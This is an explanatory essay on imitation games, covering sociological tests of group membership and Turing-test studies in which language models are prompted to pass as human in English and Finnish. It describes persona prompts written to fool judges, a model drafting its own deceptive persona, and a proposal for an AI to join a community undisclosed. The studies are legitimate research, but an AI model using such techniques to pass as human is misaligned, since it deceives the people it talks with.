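Researchers in Finland have used the game to study relations between the majority and minorities. *The Native Finns and the Finnish Somali* (2018), a conference paper, describes two experiments in Helsinki with 20 native Finns and 20 Finnish Somalis. Somalis first came to Finland in large numbers as refugees in the 1990s, and they remain relatively excluded from the social life of the majority. The researchers treat success at imitation as a sign of how open or closed a group is. If few native Finns can pass as Somali, few have had the chance to learn how Finnish Somalis talk about their lives. The paper announces a preliminary analysis but gives no scores, so it is useful here for its reasoning. *Searching for lasting biculturalism* uses the game to examine whether members of Finland's Swedish-speaking minority, most of whom speak both Swedish and Finnish fluently,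 are equally at home in both cultures.

Collins and Evans expect minorities to do better in such games because they have had more exposure to the majority. Arminen, Segersven and Simonen (2019), in *Active and latent social groups and their interactional expertise*, dispute this. They examined how players show their expertise during the game and concluded that the gap depends on whether a group is active or latent. Members of an active group, such as perhaps practising Christians, maintain its boundaries. A latent group is only a category that people happen to fall into, such as perhaps people who have no religion and seldom think about it.

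The distinction matters because the judges write the questions. A practising Christian can ask about things that every member of a congregation would know. An unreligious judge needs a question that only an unreligious person could answer well, and such a question may not exist. If none exists, a Christian posing as unreligious will pass easily, even with little understanding of unreligious people. Arminen and colleagues conclude that the minority only appears to have greater expertise.

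The same doubt applies to the 86% for blind people. Sighted judges have rarely had to consider what sets them apart as sighted, and they may have asked easy questions. The experiment by Arsal and colleagues avoids this problem because its participants all described the same task and no judge had to invent a question. Its support for immersion suggests that the blind players' success was at least partly real. But it is unclear how much of the gap between 86% and 13% comes from understanding and how much from the questions.

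### Posing as a political opponent

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a political version of the game, which he called an ideological Turing test, in a blog post on Econlib (2011). Another economist, Paul Krugman, had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, doubted it. In his test, he would join a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, and Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

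Caplan's reason for confidence was much like Collins's explanation of the blind players' success. Libertarian economists learn Krugman's view of the world as part of their degree, Caplan wrote, whereas Krugman would have to study theirs in his spare time. Caplan also called the ability to pass "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". That seems too generous, because if people pass because of immersion, a libertarian who grew up among liberals could pass without being especially fair-minded.

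Bet On It's *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* discusses a precursor to this idea, an experiment that Dawes and colleagues published in 1972, in which hawks and doves wrote statements of both positions. Hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 hawkish statements written by doves and 11 of the 40 written by other hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dovish statements written by hawks and 8 of the 40 written by doves, so the doves exaggerated their opponents' views more than the hawks did.

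The law professor Ilya Somin later tried Caplan's challenge informally by writing liberal arguments for his readers. He admits in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* that more of them thought he had failed than succeeded. But they knew beforehand that he was a libertarian, whereas the physicists who judged Collins knew only that one of the two respondents was a sociologist.

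Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a much larger trial, using data from 2019. In it, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or why they were Republicans. Half of them posed as supporters of the other party, with a bonus for anyone who convinced most readers. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and earned money for correctly guessing which were genuine. They did no better than chance. Their sensitivity (d'), which measures how well a judge tells two sources apart regardless of any general bias towards one answer, was close to zero.

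The readers were also no better at spotting impostors in their own party than in the other one. That is hard to reconcile with the sociologists' view that a judge needs to belong to the group. Perhaps all Americans hear so much about both parties that each side knows the other's arguments well. Or perhaps writing 100 words of one's own choosing is too easy, because an impostor can leave out whatever he doesn't know. The real and fake statements did differ, since a statistical model could tell them apart about 70% of the time. But nobody could question the writers, so the experiment left out the part of the game that Collins and Evans rely on most.

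Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, scored imitations by agreement instead of guessing. They recruited British people from both sides of the arguments over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Six hundred of them each wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. A writer passed if real opponents agreed with the imitated reasons at least as much as with reasons from the opponents' own side. The researchers found high levels of mutual understanding on all three topics, and people who passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational.

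This test is easier to pass than Caplan's, because a vegan may well agree with a sentence saying that animals suffer on farms without believing that a vegan wrote it. The subject also seems to matter. Experimental History mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the American health insurance reform.

### Understanding, acting and stereotypes

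Someone may pass by acting well, or by knowing the stereotype of a group without understanding its members. Collins and Evans do not define interactional expertise as passing, partly because most of their results compare whole groups and so provide little information about any one player. Group comparisons also help answer the objection about acting. Acting talent could explain how one person fooled the judges, but to explain the gap between blind and sighted players, it would have to be far more common among the blind.

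Stereotypes are harder to deal with. The method guards against them by emphasising experience and using judges from the group. Knowing what people generally say about blindness gives an imitator limited help in describing a particular difficulty and how he or she got round it. A blind judge should also notice a caricature that would satisfy a sighted one. Collins and colleagues assume that judges from outside the group would mistake more imitators for members, but in 2017 they still listed this as a future experiment. The result for Democrats and Republicans shows that the assumption can be wrong, at least when judges cannot ask questions.

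Neither defence helps against a stereotype that is accurate, or one that members of the group believe about themselves. An imitator who has learnt it from films will give the answers the judge expects, and may look more typical than the genuine respondent. This is a serious problem if the score is supposed to measure understanding, but a smaller one if it measures only credible membership, since a group often accepts people who repeat what it likes to hear about itself.

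Even full acceptance would not make the imitator a sincere member. Brand and colleagues note that no test of imitation can show what the imitator believes. In 1978 Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs, posed as an aspiring white supremacist in phone calls with members of the Ku Klux Klan. He was so convincing that the local chapter eventually wanted to put him in charge. A white colleague had to go in his place when the Klan expected to meet him in person.

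## Can a language model pass as a member of a particular community?

A language model can pass as a member of a group only where nobody needs to meet it, just as Stallworth could pass as a white supremacist only over the phone. It might still do well in text. Collins and Evans think people become fluent in a group's talk by spending years in conversation with its members. A model hasn't done this, but developers have trained it on an enormous amount of their writing. Researchers can test how well that training lets it pass by giving it the imitator's part in the sociologists' game.

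### Rock climbers

Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, ran a pilot study of this kind with rock climbers and ChatGPT-4. The climbers could ask anything they thought would separate a fellow climber from the machine. The chatbot passed in several areas of climbing talk but fell short on experience, especially bodily experience. Segersven and Mannila's summary of the study, in *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, says that the chatbot's jargon and knowledge of climbing were convincing, but what it wrote about fear and the discipline of training was not.

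Dreyfus would have expected this result, since he thought that a talking lion would have no concept of a chair. It is harder for Collins to explain, because climbers presumably talk about fear a good deal, and on his theory someone who has never climbed could learn that talk from them. But the result doesn't show which of them is right. The model may have failed because it has no body, or because climbers publish less about their fear than they tell each other. ChatGPT-4 is also an old model, and Segersven and Arminen say only that it "still" falls short.

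The grant application *What Sets Us Apart?* (Segersven, 2024) proposed games with vegans and scientists as well as climbers to examine embodiment, morality and tacit knowledge, which it describes as known limits of AI.

Other groups can now run such games using the Competence Imitation Game, a public browser-based tool built by a team at the University of Helsinki. The organiser chooses a field, such as journalism, parenting or school mathematics, and can write the prompt. One member acts as judge, another answers sincerely, and a language model poses as a fellow member. Trainee teachers, linguistics students and working programmers have tried prototypes.

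The tool is meant for research and for teaching AI literacy, the ability to use AI and evaluate it critically. Players discuss their verdicts afterwards. Segersven and Mannila set no fixed lesson because they think practitioners may notice things about AI in their own field that an outside teacher would miss. They say the tool's value for teaching is still largely unexplored.

### Why Finnish looked like a hard case

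Models had already passed Turing-style tests in English with American participants. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, asked whether one could also pass in Finland. If passing depends on how the imitator compares with a particular group, a model that passes among Americans may not pass among Finns.

Segersven and Henttonen registered a prediction before the experiment that judges would beat chance at identifying the model, and they had several reasons. Language models learn from text, and there is much less of it in Finnish than in English. Formal and colloquial Finnish also differ markedly, so published text may be a poor guide to how Finns chat. Finns use AI more than most Europeans, so they might recognise its style. Finally, in earlier imitation games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in Finland, found it hard to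 pass as majority Finns.

They recruited volunteers through Tampere University's participant database over two weeks in May 2026. Of the 66 people who registered, 36 completed the experiment. Those who registered were 19 to 65 years old, with an average age of 37. About three quarters were women, and 83% used language models at least once a month.

Everyone played on the Helsinki tool, in Finnish, as judge and human respondent at the same time. The software paired each player with the next one to log in, and the last with the first. In each round, the judge typed a question to both the human respondent and ChatGPT 5.2, then saw both answers at once. The judge chose the answer that seemed human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and gave a reason. Judges had to complete at least three rounds before giving a final verdict on the whole exchange. They asked about five questions on average and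 thirteen at most. Games had no time limit and took 30 to 100 minutes. ChatGPT had written its own persona prompt, and the software gave it a rough target length for each answer to match the person's.

Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 counted as undecided because the judge had chosen the lowest confidence rating. Segersven and Henttonen turned these into an identification ratio, which is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by all verdicts:

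(17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03

A ratio of zero means that the judges did no better than chance, and a ratio of one would mean that every judge was right. The corresponding pass rate is 97%. The judgements after individual rounds were similar, with 66 correct, 70 incorrect and 42 undecided, a ratio of −0.02. Neither result differed significantly from chance, so the model passed by the criterion Segersven and Henttonen had set in advance. However, 36 verdicts are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart.

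### Four things behind a score

Segersven and Henttonen read the score as a measure of credible membership in a particular social world. Critics such as Block object that a machine may pass by mimicry alone. Their answer is that this underrates how much anyone needs to know to hold a fluent conversation with insiders, who normally learn it by taking part. On their account, judges identify an imitator when their ability to distinguish members from outsiders exceeds the imitator's fluency. The same model could therefore pass in one group and fail in another. They name at least four components of any result:

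1. The model's competence in the domain, which varies with how much of the group's language was in its training data.
2. The prompt, since a more elaborate one may improve the imitation but makes it harder to say whether the model or the prompt's author deserves the credit.
3. The markers of expertise that members share. Judges need common criteria for recognising one another, which an active group with its own language is more likely to have.
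4. The judges' AI literacy, because people who know their own group well can still be wrong about what a model can imitate.

The list is sensible, and it may explain why the results for the climbers and the Finns differed so much. Climbers seem to be an active group in the sense of Arminen and colleagues, with experiences that every member can ask about. Majority Finns, who seldom have to distinguish themselves from anyone, may be closer to a latent group. But the model also changed, from ChatGPT-4 to ChatGPT 5.2, and it is unclear which difference mattered more.

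Researchers can also use the list to explain almost any score. They can attribute a failure to the model's lack of competence in the domain, and a pass to judges who lacked good criteria or overestimated their knowledge of AI. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted a failure, partly because Finns are familiar with AI. They then explained the pass partly by poor AI literacy, since many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person when the model had usually written it. Both statements can be true, because people may use a chatbot every week without learning what it can imitate. But the explanation came after the result, and testing it would require varying one component while keeping the others fixed. The Finnish experiment couldn't do this because it had only one model, one prompt and one pool of judges.

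The result also does not show that Finnish is as easy for a model as English, because ChatGPT 5.2 is newer than GPT-4.5, the OpenAI model that passed in Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment. Finnish may well have been a handicap that a better model could overcome.

### Finnish or merely human?

The judges in Finland had to say which respondent was human, not which one was Finnish, and the persona prompt reflects this. It told the model to play a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who lived in Finland, and to reply in Finnish. Its other instructions could apply almost anywhere. The model was to be "credible as an ordinary person", leave some sentences incomplete, forget details, be a little sarcastic and write like someone used to typing quickly on a phone.

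In the games with Finnish Somalis, judges knew that both respondents were people and looked for signs that one of them was not a majority Finn. In the games with ChatGPT, they looked for signs of a machine. Clumsy Finnish could have exposed the model. But an immigrant who had recently learnt Finnish might have made many mistakes and still seemed obviously human, and a machine's tone could expose it even if its Finnish was faultless. The Finnish experiment is good evidence that the language did not expose ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT passes as a majority Finn better than a Finnish Somali does.

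The two questions are hard to separate even in a single verdict. In one trial of the Competence Imitation Game, a programmer asked what the respondents did when they got stuck on a task. One listed steps: understand the problem, check the error messages, break the problem into parts, look for help, ask colleagues. The other wrote that it depended on the problem, and that if really stuck they would ask a colleague who knew about the topic. The judge correctly chose the second answer, partly because programming problems do differ, as a programmer would know. The judge also thought the first answer looked like AI because it was a string of commas, a reason that anyone who has used a chatbot might give.

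A fairer test of membership would include human outsiders. Segersven's plan allows for this, with laypeople imitating experts and an AI playing either an expert or a layperson. If climbers caught non-climbers as often as they caught ChatGPT, and on the same questions about fear, ChatGPT's failure would be due to not being a climber. If they caught only ChatGPT, they would have been detecting a machine. An equivalent test in Finland would ask judges which respondent had grown up there and include foreigners who speak good Finnish among the imitators.

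### An hour or a couple of years

Even the right comparison would rest on about an hour of typing. Credible membership depends only on what someone says, so five good answers are some evidence of it. But groups normally get to know a newcomer over months. They remember what the newcomer said last time, ask for help and see whether the help was useful.

In *Intelligence is not deception*, the philosopher Markus Pantsar (2025) proposes having an AI system join an existing online community without telling the members that one of them is a machine. Among mathematicians, for example, it would write papers and discuss them with colleagues, perhaps for a couple of years. The researchers would then reveal that one member was a machine. If the system had joined along with some human newcomers, the members would try to pick it out. If it had joined alone, they might rate the intelligence of several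 members, including the machine.

Pantsar wants to test intelligence and to stop rewarding deception. The experimenters would hide the system's identity by giving it a human-sounding name and perhaps a university affiliation, but its developers would not train it to seem human. If a community member asked whether it was a computer, it would say yes. Pantsar still counts this as a failure, because a member who asks is already suspicious.

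Long-term participation in a community has an advantage over an evening's game as a test of membership, because the machine has to do what members do, and members have their own reasons to get rid of a colleague who is no use to them. Members also aren't primed to expect a machine, an expectation that leads judges in ordinary Turing-style tests to mistake people for computers. But this also means they won't be looking for one, so a system that posted rarely and blandly might last for years with hardly anyone noticing it. Deceiving a whole community for that long without its consent would also be hard to justify.

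A hidden test, however long, can establish only that members accept the newcomer under a false identity. They might value everything it contributed and still refuse to call it one of them once they knew what it was, as the Klan would certainly have done with Stallworth.

### Which papers physicists ignore

The difference between talking fluently and being a member may be clearest in scientific specialties. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) starts from a survey in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard way of detecting the waves. The author was a physics professor, and one recipient remarked that he "knows how to write a scientific paper". The recipients still recognised the paper as fringe science and did not study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had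 achieved little, and the journal's contributors mostly cited one another. The paper also looked like a typical attack on relativity, a cause that most physicists consider long dead.

Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements by talking in small, closed groups, and that language models have access only to what somebody has written down. Their example is an early type of gas laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram would naturally stand its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied the group's habit of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the electrode. This kept a connecting wire short, which was essential, but people could follow the habit without knowing that. The explanation became widely understood only later, and until then scientists could not have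 learned from reading how to make the laser work.

The argument is stronger for the laser than for the fringe paper, because citation patterns and publication records are written down. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text. They reply that a rule based on what is common in the literature would exclude every new idea, whereas physicists sometimes consider a wild one. For example, physicists gave a hearing to Joe Weber, who claimed that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone else believed.

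When a physicist says "never heard of him", it suggests that the person doesn't count in the physicist's specialty, because physicists have usually heard of the people who do. A language model may have been trained on the cranks as well, so whether it has come across a name may be less informative. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, where they call the breadth of a model's exposure to science a possible handicap.

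Collins and Thorne's own experiment used the Monty Hall puzzle and did not ask any model to judge the fringe paper or pass as a physicist. In the puzzle, a contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant doubles the chance of winning a car by switching to the remaining box. In April 2025 they gave 20 models a version set after an apocalypse, and all 20 advised switching. They also asked 14 people and kept the ten replies with a usable explanation. All ten respondents considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

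Collins and Thorne go too far when they conclude from such cases that models fail on new kinds of question until people have written about them. AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, as the Fields medallists acknowledge, and nobody had written down the solutions. Collins and Thorne allow for success in fields whose procedures are so settled that research consists of set puzzles, but famous open problems hardly fit that description. The mathematical results do not refute their narrower claim that some of what specialists know is not yet in writing.

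Collins, Grote and colleagues come closer to testing it. They asked a panel of models to write up LIGO's supposed discovery of a neutron star of ten solar masses orbiting a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star cannot be so heavy, and none noticed that the system's waves would be too low in frequency for LIGO to detect. They also asked the models whether detectors could pick up an unusual "breathing" type of wave. Most answers were bland accounts of how detectors work, and some included bizarre suggestions that overlooked, for example, that nobody can reorient a large detector.

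A physicist acting as judge could use questions like these. But the models were not tested against a human here. The first prompt also asked for a paper, not an opinion on whether the discovery was possible, so an obliging student might have written it too.

The models did well on established facts. Two physicists gave ChatGPT 5.1 between 6 and 10 marks out of 10 for its answers to eleven questions about gravitational waves and a constant in atomic physics. The team then instructed versions of the same model to treat ten fringe papers as authoritative, and these versions scored between 0 and 2. The team members who were not physicists could not have told the good answers from the bad without help, which supports the sociologists' rule that judges should belong to the group. The low scores don't show that a model would choose fringe science without such instructions.

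Collins has twice passed imitation games about gravitational-wave physics and has now spent 45 years among the people who study it. Yet he and Thorne write that he lacks an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, which a model would also lack even if it could listen in on the physicists' conversations. If they are right, a judge trying to expose Collins or a model should ask which papers in an unfamiliar pile are worth reading, rather than asking about detectors.

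## Why do Turing tests of language models disagree?

Results differ even more among tests in which judges only have to identify the human, without involving specialists such as climbers or physicists. In one experiment, judges picked a language model as the human in 73% of games. In another, they picked the model in only one of 37 games. Both experiments used Turing's three-party form and gave the model a human character to play, yet the researchers drew opposite conclusions about whether a machine has passed.

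### Three games out of four

The 73% comes from Jones and Bergen. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human respondent. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and the other with a machine, and had up to five minutes to question both. This produced 1,023 games.

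GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, each played with and without a persona prompt. GPT-4o played only without one. The plain prompt still gave the models some help. It told them that they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human, and it added the participants' instructions and some recent news. The persona prompt also described a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture. The win rates, meaning the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human, were as follows:

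| Machine | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5's 73% and GPT-4o's 21% came from different prompts, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the models alone. The fair comparison is between GPT-4.5's 36% and GPT-4o's 21%, which came from the same prompt.

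ELIZA served as a check on the judges, as in 2024. Inattentive judges who guessed would give any machine a win rate of about 50%, which counts as a pass, but ELIZA's win rate was well below that in both groups.

ELIZA still won almost a quarter of its games. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, take this as a sign that the set-up was flawed. If all the mistakes about ELIZA came from guessing, nearly half the judges must have been guessing, since a guess is right half the time. That is probably an overestimate, because many judges gave reasons for choosing ELIZA. Guessing moves a win rate towards 50%, so it can't explain GPT-4.5's 73%. But it could raise a weaker machine's win rate, so LLaMa's 56% is less secure.

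Five minutes is not long to question two respondents, so the version of the study published in the journal PNAS in May 2026 adds 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 online workers. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had in the five-minute games, which could be due to the longer games or the change of model. LLaMa's results are better evidence of the effect of game length because it played both lengths against people from the same website. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56% in the longer games, but that drop could be chance.

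### One mistake in 37 games

In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) object that no earlier experiment had followed Turing's instructions. They therefore ran each of his two games 37 times at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. One game involved a machine, and the other involved a man posing as a woman.

Each participant played once, in one role. The judge sat in a separate room with a laptop for each conversation and practised beforehand with a dummy chatbot. There was no time limit. The judge gave a verdict by labelling one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN" with sticky notes. Students and staff from computer science and philosophy could not take part in the computer game, because Turing had said judges should not be experts on machines.

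The machine was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, and 36 of the 37 judges identified it. In the parlour game, 16 of 37 judges (43%) correctly told the man from the woman, which did not differ reliably from chance. This fits Collins's early work, which did not find much difference in how well men and women imitate each other.

Turing's criterion required GPT-4-Turbo to mislead judges about as often as the men did, but it misled them 3% of the time, compared with 57% for the men. It would also have failed against a benchmark of 50%, so the choice of baseline does not explain why this experiment disagrees with the Californian one.

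An earlier, much smaller study by Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría had a similar result. Rahimov and colleagues report that judges picked out ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten WhatsApp games lasting about seven minutes each.

### A test with no people to recognise

Rahimov and colleagues tried to show that the design of the test determines the result. They gave the same model two versions of the test, using judges from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online tasks. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, has about one billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, compared with 405 billion in the LLaMa tested in California.

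In the simple version, the judge chatted for two minutes with one partner, which was always the AI, and then said whether it was a human or an AI. In the enhanced version, the judge questioned a person and the model side by side for five minutes. Participants first had to pass a quiz on their instructions, and the judge and the human respondent each earned an extra 50 cents if the judge was right.

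Judges did better in the enhanced version. Without a persona prompt, their accuracy was 68% in the simple version and 93% in the enhanced one. With a prompt that asked for typos, sarcasm and personal anecdotes, it was 44% and 71%.

These figures are poor evidence that a better test exposes a weak machine, though the idea is plausible. Since the simple version had no human respondents, a judge who always answered "AI" would have scored 100%. Accuracy in that version measures only how readily judges said "AI", and nobody knows how often they would have said it about a real person. The enhanced version also changed the time, format, instructions and pay at once.

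The prompt's effect within each version is clearer. The prompt raised the share of judges who took the model for a person from 32% to 56% in the simple version and from 7% to 29% in the enhanced one.

### What could explain the gap?

| Experiment | Model | Prompt | Duration | Judges | Baseline | Judges who took the machine for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, short games | GPT-4.5 | Introverted 19-year-old, or plain | Up to 5 minutes | Students and online workers | Chance, with ELIZA as a check | 73% with persona, 36% without |
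| Jones and Bergen, long games | GPT-5 | Introverted 19-year-old | 15 minutes | Online workers | Chance, with ELIZA as a check | 59% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Student who writes formally | No limit, 14 minutes on average | People at one university, in a laboratory | Man posing as a woman | 3% |
| Rahimov and colleagues, simple | Llama 3.2 1B | Quirky person, or none | 2 minutes | Online workers | None, and no human respondents | 56% with persona, 32% without |
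| Rahimov and colleagues, enhanced | Llama 3.2 1B | Quirky person, or none | 5 minutes | Online workers | Comparison with a person | 29% with persona, 7% without |

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that the tests disagree because of their time limits. They argue that a short game puts judges under pressure, and that a machine can use up the clock by giving long answers. Their data offer little support for this. Longer games were not reliably more or less accurate, and all the judges who decided within five minutes were right, though judges made only one error in the computer games, which limits what the data can show. In Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games, which were about as long as the average computer game in New Zealand, the models still won more than half the time. ChatGPT 5.2 passed in Finland in games that took at least half an hour. In California, a model could not gain much by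 giving long answers, because the interface capped each message at 300 characters.

The model tested is a better candidate explanation, since GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and much older than the models available in August 2026, when the revised paper appeared. Temtsin and colleagues think their result may hold for other language models too, but this is hard to accept when newer ones have passed other Turing tests. GPT-4-Turbo's age may not fully explain the result, however, because in two-party tests with a persona prompt, judges had taken GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77% of the time.

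The New Zealand prompt may not have helped the model pass as human. It described a University of Canterbury student with a unisex name who was to answer "in formal language" and also make frequent grammatical mistakes. In *Judging the Judges*, by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, excessive formality was among the reasons people gave for deciding that a respondent was a machine.

The prompt also told the model to wait before answering, to imitate a person thinking and typing. A language model cannot pause by itself. Jones and Bergen used separate software to delay messages, but Temtsin and colleagues mention none. If the replies arrived within a second or two, their speed alone may have been enough for the judges to identify the model.

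The judges in New Zealand also played only once, in a supervised room and after practice, whereas those in California played several rounds and kept switching roles. No experiment has separated the effects of all these differences, but the model, the prompt and the speed of the replies seem more likely to matter than the time limit.

### How much depends on the prompt

The best evidence on prompts comes from a two-party test that Jones and Bergen ran on a public website and reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). They tried 45 combinations of model, prompt and temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Judges took GPT-4 for a person in 6% of games with the worst prompt and 50% with the best. The 6% is rough because the software used successful prompts more often, and the worst one was used in only 18 games.

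Small changes to the prompt or temperature also mattered. The best prompt asked for some spelling and grammar mistakes, and when Jones and Bergen asked for a few instead, its success rate fell from 50% to 35%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 reduced it to 30%, although temperature had no consistent effect on other prompts.

Rathi and colleagues found similar differences with GPT-4o when students read transcripts of finished conversations. The students judged the model human 84% of the time when its prompt asked for informal, misspelt messages, 64% when it asked for a sarcastic, moody manner, and 30% when it only stated the goal. A researcher who tried only one of these prompts could have reported a clear pass or a clear failure, depending on the prompt.

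Jones and Bergen think it matters little whether the credit for a pass belongs to the model or to whoever wrote the prompt, not least because a model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. In the PNAS version, however, they also call the failures with the plain prompt significant. GPT-4.5 had been told the goal and given useful background, but it still did not behave in a way that judges found human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that would take.

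Segersven and Henttonen regard the prompt as part of the performance. Whoever writes a persona draws on knowledge of the culture, language models and what judges expect. If an American team and a Finnish team each wrote a persona for the same model, a difference between their results might show only that one team was better at inventing characters. Jones and Bergen's position is reasonable if the worry is deception, since a fraudster can write a prompt too, but it doesn't help anyone compare two countries or two models.

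### Letting the model write its own part

Segersven and Henttonen tried to limit their own influence on the prompt by asking ChatGPT to write it. They told it in Finnish that they were organising a Turing test on the role of language and culture, and asked for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. They used its reply in every game, adding only an instruction about length.

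The resulting prompt stated that the aim was not to appear intelligent or helpful. It advised against lists, textbook structure, balanced argument, constant friendly validation and understanding everything too quickly, all of which tend to reveal that a writer is a chatbot.

It also counts against Bergen's suggestion, at least for newer models, because ChatGPT could describe what would appear human when it was asked directly. GPT-4.5 might have done the same if it had been asked to plan a character before playing one. Alternatively, ChatGPT may have learnt from published persona prompts, possibly including Jones and Bergen's, since the young, casual, slightly sarcastic Finn it described has a lot in common with the characters they invented.

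Other teams can make the same request in another language or about another group, which makes experiments easier to compare. But a model can answer the same request differently each time, and the 2023 results show how differently two prompts can perform. A fair comparison between countries would probably need several model-written prompts in each. Segersven and Henttonen accept that their method does not remove the researcher's influence, because the researcher still words the request and chooses the model.

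### Characters with an excuse

A persona can also lower the judge's expectations. Temtsin and colleagues compare Jones and Bergen's earlier character, who was young, sassy and bad at maths, to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Goostman's supporters announced that it had passed the Turing test, but judges may have excused mistakes from a foreign child that would have given away a chatbot posing as an adult.

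Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, traces the trick of hiding poor replies behind a persona back to PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that played a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read its transcripts could not tell it from real patients, but one expects evasive and irrelevant replies from someone with paranoia. Weizenbaum, ELIZA's author, responded with a parody in which he proposed a model of an autistic patient who never answers, and noted that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

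The first Loebner contest, in 1991, let each entrant choose a topic. The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", so its nonsensical replies still fit the subject. Five of the ten judges took it for a person.

Jones and Bergen's 19-year-old persona has some of the same advantages, since judges don't expect long or knowledgeable answers from a teenager who isn't trying very hard. These low expectations help less in a three-party game, though, because the judge can always choose the other respondent as the human.

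### Matching the length of an answer

Language models tend to write more than people do. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), an experiment in which people and AI agents chatted in groups, the agents' messages averaged more than three times the length of the people's. A judge who noticed this could identify the machine by message length alone.

The Finnish experiment dealt with differences in length by giving the model the length of the human's answer as a target. It also showed both answers at once, which hid any difference in speed. Segersven and Henttonen describe the target as a word count, but the prompt gives it as a character count.

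Matching the lengths prevents judges from identifying the model by how long its answers are, which has nothing to do with knowing Finland. But it also gives the model information about the person's answer, while the person gets none about the model's. If a judge asks about the weekend and the person replies in four words, the model's reply will be about as short, so it can't give itself away by writing a paragraph. People who write at length to prove they are human also gain less by it, because the model's answer becomes longer too.

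This matching could distort comparisons between groups, because a model that faces people who write little also has to write little, and so has fewer chances to make a mistake. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that the matching may have helped ChatGPT and that they don't know by how much. They suggest running games with and without the matching.

### The person in the other window

In a three-party game, the machine wins only when a particular person fails to convince the judge. The judge compares both respondents with his or her own idea of how people behave, and a machine can fit that idea better than a person does. Rahimov and colleagues argue that a win rate above 50% must mean that the experiment went wrong, since a perfect imitation could at best tie with the original. Their argument assumes that all people are equally convincing, but Jones and Bergen point out that if two real people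 competed, one might well seem more human than the other. They wonder whether the people in their study would have matched GPT-4.5 if those people had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

The human respondents' effort probably affects the results. A bored respondent who types "idk" makes it easier for the machine to pass. The students in California took part for course credit and the online workers for a fee, with no bonus for convincing the judge. Rahimov and colleagues paid their human respondents for being recognised as human, and the respondents in New Zealand came to a laboratory and sat in front of a camera. Participants in Finland had a chance of winning a gift card, and each had to answer one judge's questions while judging someone else. None of these studies varied the respondents' effort on its own, so its effect is unknown.

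There is clearer evidence that typing style affects judges' verdicts. In the 2023 experiment, judges often gave a machine's slang and abbreviations as a reason for thinking it human, but rarely said this of real people. The machine had been prompted to write informally, while the people typed as they usually did. Rathi and colleagues print two conversations in which the judge was completely confident and wrong. One judge took a real person for an AI, partly because the person's replies seemed robotic and partly because the judge thought nobody brings chips and guacamole to a Thanksgiving party with friends. The other took GPT-4o for a human because it wrote "hbu" and "prob".

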